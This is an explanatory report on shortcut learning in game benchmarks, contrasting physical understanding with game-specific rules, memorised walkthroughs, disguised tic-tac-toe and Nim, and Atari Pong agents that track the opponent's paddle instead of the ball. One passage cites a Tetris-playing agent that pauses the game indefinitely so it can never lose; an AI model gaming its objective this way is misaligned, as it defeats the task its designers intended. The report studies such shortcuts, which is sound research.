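# Shortcut Learning in Game-Based Agent Benchmarks: Physical Understanding or Game-Specific Rules

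## Two explanations for a high score in a game

Researchers have long used games to test artificial intelligence because a game provides a scene to observe, buttons to press and a score, and a program can play it thousands of times at little expense. The program that plays is called an agent, which is a system that observes an environment, chooses actions and receives a score for the outcome. Its policy maps what it has observed to what it does next. A high score does not by itself show that the agent has any wider ability. An agent that finishes a game full of speeding cars and falling crates may have learned how bodies move and collide, or it may have learned only that a yellow marker shows where to go next and that a certain guard always turns left.

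In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to collect more of it. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, can play a game without any training on it. Software passes the screen to the model, and the model writes the next action. Most games with moving objects run a physics engine, the program that computes how those objects move and collide. The engine uses physics parameters, such as the strength of gravity, friction and bounciness, which a developer can change by editing numbers.

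Agents of both kinds can now finish whole commercial games. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent that takes raw pixels as input and controls the keyboard and mouse. It finished the main storylines of Cyberpunk 2077 and Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in roughly 23 hours each. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the puzzle game Portal on its own in 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. In Portal, the player opens two linked holes in the walls and floors of a room, and keeps the speed gained by falling into one when coming out of the other. A model could solve such a room by working out the fall or by remembering one of the many walkthroughs that players have published since 2007, and completing the game does not show which it did.

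### Shortcuts and intended solutions

In machine learning, the general form of this problem is called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmark but fails under harder test conditions, such as those in the real world. The paper gives the example of a small neural network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but drops to random guessing when the shapes appear in other positions. It had learned the positions rather than the shapes, since either was enough to classify the training pictures.

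At least three rules solve the original task: classify by shape, classify by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three pass an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test, which draws its examples from the same source as the training set. An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, whose examples differ systematically from the training set, can separate them. The pixel-counting rule fails when the objects vary in size, and the location rule fails when they are moved. Unlike a shortcut, a rule learned through ordinary overfitting already fails the i.i.d. test.

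Geirhos and colleagues find the same pattern in agents and animals. A program trained to play Tetris learned to pause the game so that it could never lose. Robots trained in simulation often perform poorly in the real world because their policies have adapted to details of the simulator. Rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls turned out to be smelling the paint. From such cases, Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan that nobody should credit a system with a high-level ability when shortcut learning is an adequate explanation. The rule requires evidence from whoever claims the ability, but it does not establish that the ability is absent, and they say that neural networks may well acquire such abilities.

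What counts as the intended solution is, in their words, "in the eye of the beholder". If the aim of a game is to finish the story, a player should learn which conversation opens which gate. This becomes a shortcut only when someone treats finishing the story as evidence that the agent understands falling, friction or momentum.

### A game as a decision process

The standard mathematical description of a game, for an agent, is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s*; the agent takes an action *a*; a transition function *T* gives the probabilities of the next state *s′*; and a reward function *R* pays out a number *r*. If the agent sees only part of the state, say a picture of the screen and not the engine's full record of positions and speeds, the process is partially observable (a POMDP). Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *IPR-1*, who train an agent on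 a large collection of games, add a symbol φ for the physics parameters of each game. Slightly simplified, their notation reads:

*s′* ~ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*; φ)  and  *r* = *R*(*s*, *a*)

Gravity, friction and mass are part of φ, which determines what happens next. The reward *R* encodes what the designers want the player to achieve, and RL searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

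Most commercial games do not fit this division neatly. A gate that opens once the player has spoken to the right character is also a transition, and so is an opponent's fixed behaviour. *T* therefore contains both physical laws and game-specific rules, and an agent that maximises reward needs only the parts of each that affect the reward. If φ also stays the same throughout training, a policy can be perfect by learning which jumps work, without representing gravity as something that could vary.

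Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of the formalism in which each episode of play has a context, such as a level number, a colour scheme or a friction value. The context stays constant within an episode but may change between episodes, and the agent may or may not be able to see it. Researchers test zero-shot generalisation by training an agent on one set of contexts and testing it on another, with no further training in between. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues note that much RL research has instead evaluated policies on the same environment used to train them.

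Scores need a scale before anyone can compare them across games. The usual one is the human-normalised score:

(agent − random) / (human − random)

where "random" is the score of a player that presses buttons at random, the random baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) spells out the reading: 1 is human level, a value near 0 is about as good as random play, and a negative value is worse. Take Atari Pong, a table-tennis game to 21 points in which the final margin runs from −21 to 21. The customary reference scores are −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for a human. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained one agent, DIAMOND, to an average margin of 19.7. Its normalised score is (19.7 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7), or about 1.14. Another of their agents, DreamerV3, lost by 5.5 points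 on average and still comes out at 0.43, because random play loses by so much more.

A score of 1.14 measures an agent's results. The agent could reach that score by predicting the ball's flight, or by following anything else on the screen that happens to move in step with the ball.

### The argument about story-driven games

*DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu et al., August 2025) argues that most existing game agents operate in "narrative-driven environments", where progress depends on "scripted storylines or discrete mechanics". Its examples are agents for Grand Theft Auto, an escape-room game, StarCraft II, Red Dead Redemption 2 and Civilization VI. A discrete mechanic is a rule that moves the game forward in definite steps, as when a player pays a fixed price for a unit or picks up a key. The paper argues that agents can learn "game-specific rules and heuristics" in such games without inferring the physical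 laws of the world on the screen.

The word "allow" is important because Xu and colleagues base the claim, which appears in their survey of related work, on how the games are built. They ran no experiments on any of the agents they list. Their own measurements come from different players and games, namely 17 VLMs on six sets of physics puzzles.

If a player can win a game without physical understanding, then winning is poor evidence of that understanding. But the game's design cannot establish whether a given agent lacks it. A model trained on a large part of the internet might know a great deal of physics and never need to use it in Civilization.

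The argument is also stronger for some games than for others. Civilization is turn-based, and players don't have to anticipate how anything will accelerate or bounce. In Grand Theft Auto and Red Dead Redemption 2, cars and horses move in real time, and some skill with moving bodies clearly helps, since a player who cannot judge braking distance will crash. Zou reports that low-level control is no longer the main bottleneck for Lumine 2, whose recurring failures point to memory and to learning within a session. But the constants that determine a given car's braking distance stay the same throughout the game, so good driving could come from understanding friction or from habits tuned to one value of it.

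### Three agents and a launcher

A toy example shows how the same score can have different explanations. A launcher on flat ground fires a ball at 10 metres per second, and the agent chooses the angle θ. Without air resistance, the ball lands at a distance of *v*² · sin 2θ / *g*, where *v* is the launch speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With *g* = 10 m/s², this distance is 10 · sin 2θ metres. The target is 5 metres away, and since sin 30° is one half, an angle of 15° hits it.

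Agent A has memorised that this target needs 15°. Agent B knows the formula and assumes that *g* is 10. Agent C knows the formula and estimates *g* from the motion it sees. All three hit the target every time and score 100%.

Now the experimenter sets *g* to 5 m/s². The range becomes 20 · sin 2θ metres, so a shot at 15° lands at 10 metres, twice the distance to the target, and the correct angle is about 7.2°. Agents A and B both fire at 15° and miss. Agent C may do better, depending on what it can observe. If it sees a pebble fall 2.5 metres before the first shot, it can work out the new gravity from the fall time, which is 1 second instead of 0.7, and hit the target on its first try. If it sees only a still picture of the launcher and the target, it has no reason to change its estimate of gravity and also misses.

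The agents differ more on the second shot. Agent B has seen its ball land at 10 metres, so it puts that distance into the formula, finds *g* = 5 and fires at 7.2°. Agent A has no formula, so it can only repeat its first shot or lower the angle one degree at a time. If it lowers the angle, its eighth correction lands the ball within 20 centimetres of the target, even though the agent has no notion of gravity.

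A test that separates physical understanding from habit must therefore include a change and let the agents observe it. All three agents look perfect if nothing changes. If they have no chance to observe the change, all three look equally ignorant, and an experimenter who concludes that none of them understands projectiles is wrong about two. The number of attempts also matters, because trial and error will eventually produce the same results as calculation.

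Whether an agent has had a chance to observe a change depends on what changed. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) classifies object properties by how they can be observed. Size and position can be observed in a single frame, velocity only over time, and mass and electric charge only when objects interact, unless the designers have provided a visual cue, such as making heavier objects larger. Gravity is a property of the whole environment, but its strength cannot be determined from a single image of objects at rest. The policy must also be able to use what it observes. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that takes in the history of an episode, not just the current state, can adapt while it plays, even under a zero-shot rule that forbids further training.

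Some recent language models behave like agent A. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models play text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules over repeated episodes. The weaker models sometimes repeated actions that had stopped working. In one run of a game where the player must find out which dishes a king will accept, GPT-5 Mini kept choosing dishes by their position on the menu, regardless of what the king had refused. Stronger models such as Claude Opus 5 tested their guesses about the rules and revised them. These results show that the difference between agent A and the other two can appear in the record of play, although the games don't involve physics.

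### What a test can change

Halving gravity is one of many possible changes. The table lists six levels at which an experimenter can alter a game, with the launcher as the example.

| Level | Change to the launcher game | Which agents can cope |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The target turns from red to blue | All three, unless agent A tied its memory to the colour |
| Layout | The target moves from 5 to 8 metres | B and C, at about 26.6° |
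| Rules | Only shots on the high arc score | B and C, at 75°, once they know the rule |
| Physics parameters | *g* falls from 10 to 5 m/s² | C after watching something fall, B after one miss |
| Laws | Every shot now curves to the left | None with the old formula; an agent has to find a new one |
| Whole game | A basketball game with other controls | C if it recognises the same arc; B too if gravity matches |

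Researchers in this field mostly test agents by changing the layout. PHYRE, for example, is a set of two-dimensional puzzles in which the player places a ball so that two objects end up touching. Each of its two tiers has 25 templates, which are families of puzzles with the same structure, and each template yields 100 tasks that differ in details such as position and size. A new layout exposes an agent that has memorised single answers, but it is much less effective at exposing a richer version of agent A that has stored an angle for every distance. That agent would pass any number of tests with moved targets, but halving gravity would make all its stored angles wrong.

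A change to the physics parameters can leave the picture unchanged. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) describes objects that look the same but have a different mass, friction or elasticity, such as a new tennis ball that bounces higher than any before it. A change to the physical laws means that an everyday regularity no longer holds. *InfiniteWorld* (2026), for example, includes videos in which gravity points in an unusual direction, so what a model sees points to a different answer than what it has learned. The border between these two levels is not sharp, because reversing the sign of the gravity parameter also breaks the rule that unsupported things fall.

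Zhang and colleagues held back 50 games to test performance on entirely new games. Results from such tests are the hardest to interpret, even though the tests seem the most demanding, because success may come from whatever the old and new games share. Lumine 2 completed Phantom Liberty, an expansion of Cyberpunk 2077 that was absent from its training, but the expansion keeps the original game's controls, engine and mission markers, so shortcuts that work in the original could also work in the expansion.

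Even a well-chosen change proves little if the agent can solve the task without dealing with it. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) adds eight kinds of novelty to a version of the slingshot game Angry Birds, including a pig in a new colour, a slingshot on the other side of the screen and inverted gravity. Its tasks must meet two conditions. No solution may bypass the novelty, and the chain of physical events that solves the changed task must differ from the one that solved the normal task. Without the second condition, agent A could keep firing at 15° and pass. Each trial begins with normal tasks and then switches permanently to changed ones, so that an agent can learn from its first failures. Noticing the change is trivial, as Gamage and colleagues acknowledge, because the old solution stops working, so the trials measure how well an agent adapts.

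Kirk and colleagues surveyed 55 environments and found that only 35% could vary the dynamics, which include gravity and friction, and only one varied the dynamics alone. By comparison, 76% could vary the starting state, which is roughly the layout, and 53% could vary what the agent sees. They explain that it is easier to change the look or layout of a simulated world than to build an engine whose physics an experimenter can adjust.

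## Agents in story and strategy games, and how much they recall

An agent's need for physical judgement depends on its controls as well as on the game. An agent that steers a car with the arrow keys has to brake in time, while one that can only order the car to drive to an address leaves the braking to other software. Xu and colleagues argue that agents can succeed in narrative-driven games without physical understanding, and they criticise game environments more generally for their simplified physics and high-level actions. Their argument about narrative-driven games should therefore hold to different degrees for the systems behind their examples, which are Cradle, Octopus, SwarmBrain, CivRealm and EscapeCraft.

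### What the agents see and control

Cradle plays Red Dead Redemption 2, a western in which the player rides, shoots and follows a long story. It receives screenshots and sends keyboard and mouse commands, as a person would. A VLM chooses what to do next, and the game stays paused while it does so. Octopus works in Grand Theft Auto V with much coarser actions. Its model takes images of the scene as input and writes a short program from ready-made functions, such as walking to a place or getting into a vehicle.

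SwarmBrain commands an army in StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game. Its language model reads a text summary of the battle and decides what to build and where to attack, while a separate module handles emergencies with preset responses. CivRealm and EscapeCraft are environments for testing many different agents. CivRealm runs on Freeciv, an open-source game in the style of Civilization, and describes the state of play as data or text. EscapeCraft puts the agent in a three-dimensional room, which it sees in first person and must escape by finding keys or codes.

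| System | Typical order | What other software works out | Physical judgement left to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cradle | Press a key, move the mouse | The horse's gait, all collisions | Where to steer and when to shoot |
| Octopus | Walk to the car | The route, each step, all collisions | Almost none |
| SwarmBrain | Send these units to that base | Routes, aiming, collisions between units | Rough travel times |
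| CivRealm | Move this unit one tile | The result of every move and battle | None |
| EscapeCraft | Move forward, use the key on the door | Collisions, the opening of the door | Distances and directions, but no forces |

One way to check whether a game requires physical understanding is to ask whether a false belief about gravity or friction could make the agent give a wrong order. In CivRealm it never would. In StarCraft II, players must pull a damaged unit back in time to save it. But units move at speeds set by the designers and take almost no time to start or stop, so players can work from game-specific rules, namely a short list of speeds and weapon ranges.

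A human player of Red Dead Redemption 2 or Grand Theft Auto has to judge momentum, but Octopus can call a function to move. Cradle operates the controls itself, so it needs more physical judgement, although the pauses remove much of the time pressure. Xu and colleagues' argument is therefore strong for four of the five systems and weaker for Cradle.

An agent limited to coarse actions may still need to reason about physics. In Xu and colleagues' version of the PHYRE puzzles, a model picks one of 25 grid cells and one of five sizes for a ball, and the right choice depends on how the ball will fall and what it will hit. By contrast, whether an order to walk to the car is right doesn't depend on gravity.

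### Support software and walkthroughs

The best-known story-game runs by language models are in the early Pokémon games, where the player walks around a map and fights turn-based battles, neither of which requires predicting how objects fall or bounce. According to AI Village's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, Anthropic's Claude has been playing in public with Pokémon-specific tools, including a path-finder. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025. AInauten's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* (2026) adds that Gemini was far slower than a human player, made odd repetitive mistakes and relied on custom support software. Its result therefore depended on both the model and the software.

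Researchers can measure how much the software contributes. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses six popular games and has separate support modules for perception, memory and reasoning, each of which an experimenter can switch on or off. AI Village removed the game-specific help. It gave seven agents a Linux computer each, put them in a group chat and told them to complete as many games as possible in a week, at three hours a day. They won none. The agents included GPT-5, so the result applies to an earlier generation of models, and trouble operating a computer may have contributed as much as trouble with the games.

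Famous games also raise the problem of recall. Players have published guides that list where every item is, which opponent comes next and how to beat it, and a language model trained on such text can choose the right action in a place it has never seen. In a text adventure such as the well-known Zork (1977), where the player types commands, a walkthrough is a list of the right actions in order. *Playing With AI* (2026) describes text adventures as games that require common-sense reasoning about physical objects and spatial relationships, as well as guesses about how the game works, but a player who remembers the walkthrough doesn't need to reason or guess.

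Early evidence that models recall solutions comes from *SmartPlay* (2023), a benchmark that includes the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks between three rods, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Every model could give the solution from the usual start, with all disks on the first rod, but most of them became confused after a few moves, when the disks were spread over all three rods. *SmartPlay* attributes this to how seldom such intermediate positions appear in training text. With three disks there are only 27 positions, and a player who understood the puzzle could continue from any of them.

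### Tic-tac-toe and Nim in disguise

Disguising a well-known game is a more deliberate way to test for recall. Rada and Lisý (2026) did this with tic-tac-toe and Nim in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*. Each disguise changes only the words and symbols, leaving every possible course of play intact. A model that relies on memorised positions tied to the usual board should play the disguised version worse.

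They disguised tic-tac-toe in four ways. The mildest version replaces X and O with B and W and leaves out the name of the game. In another, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe because the nine numbers fit into a magic square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three numbers does, so claiming a number is the same as marking a square. A harder version adds 5 to each number, which makes the winning total 30. The last version turns the number game into a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps.

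Nine models played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. Rada and Lisý measured the share of moves that a perfect player could have made, excluding positions where every move was equally good. They also read summaries of the models' reasoning and counted how often the summaries named tic-tac-toe. The table gives the results, in per cent, for the ordinary game and the two hardest disguises.

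| Model | Ordinary game: optimal moves | Total of 30: optimal moves | Total of 30: names the game | River story: optimal moves | River story: names the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 78.5 | 42 | 84.4 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 99.1 | 26 | 70.3 | 19 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 77.9 | 54 | 83.5 | 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 97.1 | 58 | 95.3 | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 99.5 | 41 | 100 | 76 |
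| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 98.6 | 63 | 72.1 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 99.5 | 44 | 99.1 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 83 | 100 | 98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 28 | 95.9 | 76 |

Rada and Lisý conclude that play is largely the same in every version. That is fair for the stronger models, but two of the others make far more errors with the river story. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite goes from about 4 errors per 100 moves to about 30, and Qwen 3.5 from 5 to 28.

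The results for Nim were similar. Players take stones from piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and whoever takes the last stone loses. One disguised version replaced the piles with light bulbs that players dim, and another had players add stones up to a target instead of removing them. The three strongest models scored 99% or better on every version. GPT-OSS fell from 98% to about 92% when it had to add stones.

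### Why steady play does not rule out recall

A model can recognise the disguised game, translate the position into the familiar one, recall the right move and translate it back. Suppose the opponent in the number game holds 1 and 8. The model may draw the magic square, see two marks in the right-hand column and remember to block the third square, which is 6. It could also subtract the opponent's total of 9 from 15 and get 6 without thinking of tic-tac-toe. Both methods give the same move, so counting good moves cannot show which one the model used.

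Rada and Lisý say they cannot rule out recall once a model has recognised the game. Their main evidence against it is that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite plays almost perfectly when the total is 30, though it names tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its reasoning summaries. But a model may recognise a game without naming it, so the true recognition rate may be higher.

In the river story, models that name the game more often tend to play better, and the two that play worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5, name it least. Recognising the game may help them play, but stronger models might simply be better at both recognising and playing games. The pattern does not appear when the total is 30. Comparing a single model's moves when it recognises the game and when it does not would be a better test of whether recognition helps.

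The models also wrote more per move in the river story than in the ordinary game, which fits with translation. GPT-5.4 went from about 807 tokens (word fragments) to 3,588, and GLM-5.2 went from 3,772 to 13,868. The extra text could come from converting the story into a board, but it could equally be fresh reasoning about an unfamiliar problem.

GPT-OSS's results do suggest that it relied on memorised positions. It drew 80 of 100 ordinary tic-tac-toe games against the perfect opponent but only 68 against a weaker one, which chose its moves by playing out random continuations and sometimes made mistakes. Most of the difference came from illegal or unreadable moves, which rose from 8 to 23. Rada and Lisý suggest that the weaker opponent's mistakes led to positions that are rare in training text. The scattered disks in the Tower of Hanoi are a similar case.

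Recall can also mean remembering a method, which is compatible with understanding. Perfect play in Nim follows from a formula. The player writes the pile sizes in binary and checks whether each column contains an even number of ones. If every column does, the player to move will lose against perfect play, with an exception near the end of the game. Piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 meet this condition. If the first player removes the pile of 7, the second can make every column even again by reducing the pile of 5 to 2. A model that remembers this formula still has to apply it to piles it may never have seen, much as agent B in the launcher example applies a remembered formula to a new distance.

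### Rules in unfamiliar words

In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) disguised a much wider range of games and measured a more basic skill than playing well. General Game Playing is a research field in which a program receives the rules of a game in a formal language and must play it without preparation. The rules are logical statements, such as the tic-tac-toe rule that a column is complete if the same mark stands in all three of its cells.

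The researchers gave four models the rules of 35 games, including chess, checkers and a version of Pac-Man. In one task, a model read the rules and a list of five moves and had to write down the complete resulting position. A simulator supplied the correct answer. The researchers repeated this task after replacing meaningful names in the rules, such as "cell" or "capture", with numbered placeholders, unrelated dictionary words or random strings. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over all the games.

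| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered placeholders | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 64.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Świechowski and colleagues call the decline mild and infer that the models did not need earlier exposure to the games to succeed. This reading is reasonable for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which keeps between 71% and 88% of its correct answers, but it does not fit GPT-OSS, which loses at least 79% of its correct answers. Even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between original names and numbered placeholders doubles from about 9 percentage points after one move to 18 after ten.

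A decline does not prove recall either. Human programmers also make more mistakes in code whose variables have meaningless names, because names help them keep track of what they are doing. But meaning does more than help with tracking. All four models did worse with dictionary words than with random strings, although the words are just as easy to tell apart. The everyday meanings of the words apparently interfered with rules that gave them other roles.

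The models also applied plausible rules that were missing from a game's code. In the game "farmers", a coding oversight causes a player who buys or grows one kind of goods to lose any other kind already in stock. Gemini 2.5 Pro found this mistake when the researchers asked whether the rules contained any, but when it had to predict positions, it let the player keep the goods. This is a sensible guess about what the designers intended, but a wrong prediction for the game as written. An agent with good everyday expectations can fail in the same way in a world with altered physics.

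### Rules that change or stay hidden

A disguise leaves the right move unchanged, so an agent that sees through it can still use what it remembers. If the rules change, the remembered move may be wrong. In the puzzle game Baba Is You, the rules are written in blocks of text on the playing field, and the player can change them by pushing the blocks. Walls block the way as long as the blocks WALL, IS and STOP stand in a line. If the player pushes one of these blocks out of line, walls no longer stop them. A player who relies on ordinary knowledge of walls will look for a way around, when the solution may be to remove the rule.

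van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn (2025), in *Baba is LLM*, tested six language models on 14 simple levels, which they presented as grids of characters. The best was GPT-4o. It usually described the level correctly and often proposed a reasonable solution, but the moves it listed frequently failed to carry out that solution. In two levels it wanted to break rules whose blocks the player could not push apart. In two other levels, most models read FLAG IS WIN and assumed that there was a flag on the field, although the player first had to create one. The researchers also trained two small models further on logic exercises, 289 questions about the game and 15 solved levels. Afterwards these models analysed levels better but were no better at solving them.

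The test is small and its models are from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. They also don't isolate whether models understand that rules can change, because van Wetten and colleagues found that all the models had trouble reading the grid as a two-dimensional space. An agent that cannot tell which blocks are next to each other will fail even if it understands that rules can change.

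*From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn, 2026) tests whether language models can work out the hidden rules of simple arcade games from short records of play. The rules are written in a compact description language, and each record is a series of ten grids with the action taken between one grid and the next. In the first task, a model had to match a record to one of nine game descriptions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was right about 80% of the time with descriptions written by experts, and about 45% of the time with descriptions it had written itself from the games' names. Guessing would give 11%. Qwen3-8B's training evidently gave it some information about these obscure games, but far less than it needed, so the risk that a model relies on recall depends on how famous the game is.

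In a second task, two models wrote out the rules, either directly or after making a diagram of what causes what. Four language models, including one of the two that had written the rules, compared both versions with the true rules and preferred the one made with the diagram in 52% to 81% of cases. This comparison shows only which version is better, and both may be poor.

Jiwatode and colleagues also measured how similar the text of each attempt was to the real rules, on a scale where 1 means identical. Qwen3-8B's direct attempts scored 0.56 when it was given only the record of play, and 0.67 when it was also given the grammar of the language and the rules of an unrelated game. The added material contains no evidence about the game in question, so part of the similarity comes from writing in the right format. The researchers acknowledge that the field lacks a good measure of whether a model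 has found the true causes. One such measure would be to run the reconstructed rules and check whether they predict positions that were not in the record.

Even an agent that did this task perfectly would have learned only about one game. In these arcade games, a wall blocks the player because a rule makes the player's figure step back on contact, and the next game may have a wall that kills the player. Jiwatode and colleagues speak of inferring "governing laws", but this report calls these game-specific rules.

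### Unseen games

Games that nobody has played before protect more fully against recall, because no guides to them exist. An essay in Scientific American proposes a "Gardner test", in which an AI learns the rules only when the game begins. The 2026 benchmark ARC-AGI-3 gives no instructions at all. Its games are turn-based and played on a grid of coloured cells. The player has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how many actions an agent needs compared with people.

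The computer scientist Julian Togelius of New York University and colleagues argue that AI falls short on games it has not seen before. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes them as saying that a language model facing a new game meets with "almost certain failure". NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises their reasons. RL agents become experts in the exact game they trained on, and even a shift in colours or positions can make them fail. Programs that plan ahead, like those for chess and Go, need a fast and accurate simulation, which most modern video games do not provide. Language models have learned from text rather than from long sequences of game states and actions, and their successes in well-known games often depend on software written for the specific game.

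Togelius and colleagues propose testing whether an agent can play any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or the iOS App Store after only as much playing time as a person would need. *Popular Science* reports that a curiosity-driven RL agent may need four million keyboard actions, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while people usually work out entirely new mechanics in under 10 hours. The comparison is loose, because finishing a game takes longer than working out how it works.

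Tests with newly made games support the argument. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) pits language models against RL agents in computer-generated games. The language models seldom broke the rules, and most of their failures were ordinary defeats. In one game, two players move pieces along a straight track and try to invade each other's territory. OpenAI's o1 traded pieces and left one of its own idle at the start of the track, which let the RL agent through. *AI GameStore* (2026) uses 100 games based on app-store charts, and on most of them the best models scored less than 10% of the human average.

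However, the claim of almost certain failure is too strong for the best current models. In the text games with hidden rules that Li and colleagues tested, stronger models such as Claude Opus 5 guessed at the rules and corrected their guesses. Popular Science itself mentions SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that can play three-dimensional games outside its training. These results do not meet the test that Togelius and colleagues propose, which covers a hundred commercial games and allows the same amount of time a human would get.

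### Learning rules and understanding physics

An agent can learn new rules quickly without understanding physics. Suppose that in a new game a blue tile reverses the controls and a red tile opens the exit. An agent that discovers this within ten moves and without a guide has learned efficiently, but it hasn't predicted a fall, bounce or collision. The track game that o1 lost doesn't involve such predictions either. Success in ARC-AGI-3 would be strong evidence that an agent can explore and draw conclusions, but an agent in a turn-based grid world rarely has to estimate acceleration.

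A player that understands physics can still fail at a new game. It may predict exactly where a crate will land but never discover that a door opens only after it talks to a guard. This makes the low scores in AI GameStore hard to interpret. Popular phone games often combine unfamiliar goals, small moving objects and time pressure, so a model can fail because it misread the screen, reacted too slowly, misunderstood the goal or misjudged the motion.

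The two abilities support each other in people. Togelius and colleagues note that designers make games to suit human intuition and common sense, and that players bring years of experience with real objects. Someone who sees a ledge and a gap for the first time already has an idea of what a jump will do. By contrast, according to Popular Science's account of their paper, an AI model in Minecraft may have learned to jump from one block to the next without any concept of what jumping is.

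## Atari agents that follow the wrong cue

An agent can win at Pong while largely ignoring the ball, even though winning seems to require some grasp of how the ball moves. The ball travels in straight lines and rebounds from the edges of the screen and from two paddles, and a player who judges where it will arrive can hit it back. Unlike the story games, Pong has no quests to trigger and no walkthrough to remember.

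### The opponent's paddle

In Pong, the computer moves the opposing paddle up and down to follow the ball with a small delay, so the paddle is almost always close to the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the two heights, recorded every tenth frame over 100,000 frames of random play. A correlation of 1 would mean that either height gives the other exactly.

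Suppose the opponent in Pong hits the ball at a height of 60 pixels, and the ball reaches the agent's side at a height of 120. The opponent's paddle follows the ball the whole way, so it is near 120 when the ball arrives. An agent whose only rule is to stay level with the opponent's paddle will also be near 120, and it will return the ball because its own paddle is 16 pixels tall and covers a small error. RL rewards this rule as much as it rewards watching the ball. The paddle may even be easier to watch, since the ball flickers on the screen.

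Delfosse and colleagues noticed the rule because they had built agents, called SCoBots, whose decisions a person can read. SCoBots start from a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. They calculate relations between objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them, and choose an action with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

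To check this, the researchers made the opponent invisible while leaving it in play. SCoBots and ordinary pixel-based agents both fell to about the level of random play, although the ball was still visible and moved as before. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the pixel-based agents had not revealed this weakness, because they highlighted the ball along with both paddles.

The researchers then trained SCoBots without the opponent in their list of objects. These agents won ordinary Pong by an average of 17.5 points, against 17.2 for SCoBots with the full list, so the cue was unnecessary and the score could not be used to tell which agents relied on it. The agents without the cue also kept playing well against the invisible opponent, because hiding it did not change their input. In a separate experiment, an extra reward for staying level with the ball also produced agents that did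 not rely on the opponent.

Hiding the opponent changes the image, which might lower an agent's score even if the agent doesn't rely on the opponent. A second variant, LazyEnemy, keeps the opponent on the screen but makes it stand still after returning the ball. In the example above, the opponent would stay at 60 while the ball flew to 120, and an agent that copied it would miss widely. LazyEnemy changes a game-specific rule, whereas the launcher test changed gravity. The ball moves as it did before, so an agent that relies on its motion should do no worse.

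However, an agent can pass this test without predicting anything if its paddle is fast enough to stay level with the ball. LazyEnemy separates agents that watch the opponent's paddle from agents that watch the ball. To find out which ball-watching agents also anticipate the ball's path, an experimenter would have to make the ball too fast to follow or change how it rebounds.

### Easier versions of fifteen games

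LazyEnemy is one of many variants in HackAtari, a tool that changes Atari games by overwriting values in their memory as they run. The original console had only 128 bytes of working memory, which held data such as the positions of objects and the number of lives left. HackAtari can stop the monkeys in the platform game Kangaroo from appearing, for example, but it cannot move the ladders, because their positions are not in that memory. Most of its variants therefore simplify the game by removing or freezing something.

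*HackAtari* (2024) describes the first release, which had 50 variants of 16 games. By May 2025, when *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* appeared, there were more than 220 variants of 33 games. That study used the variants to test agents trained only on the original games.

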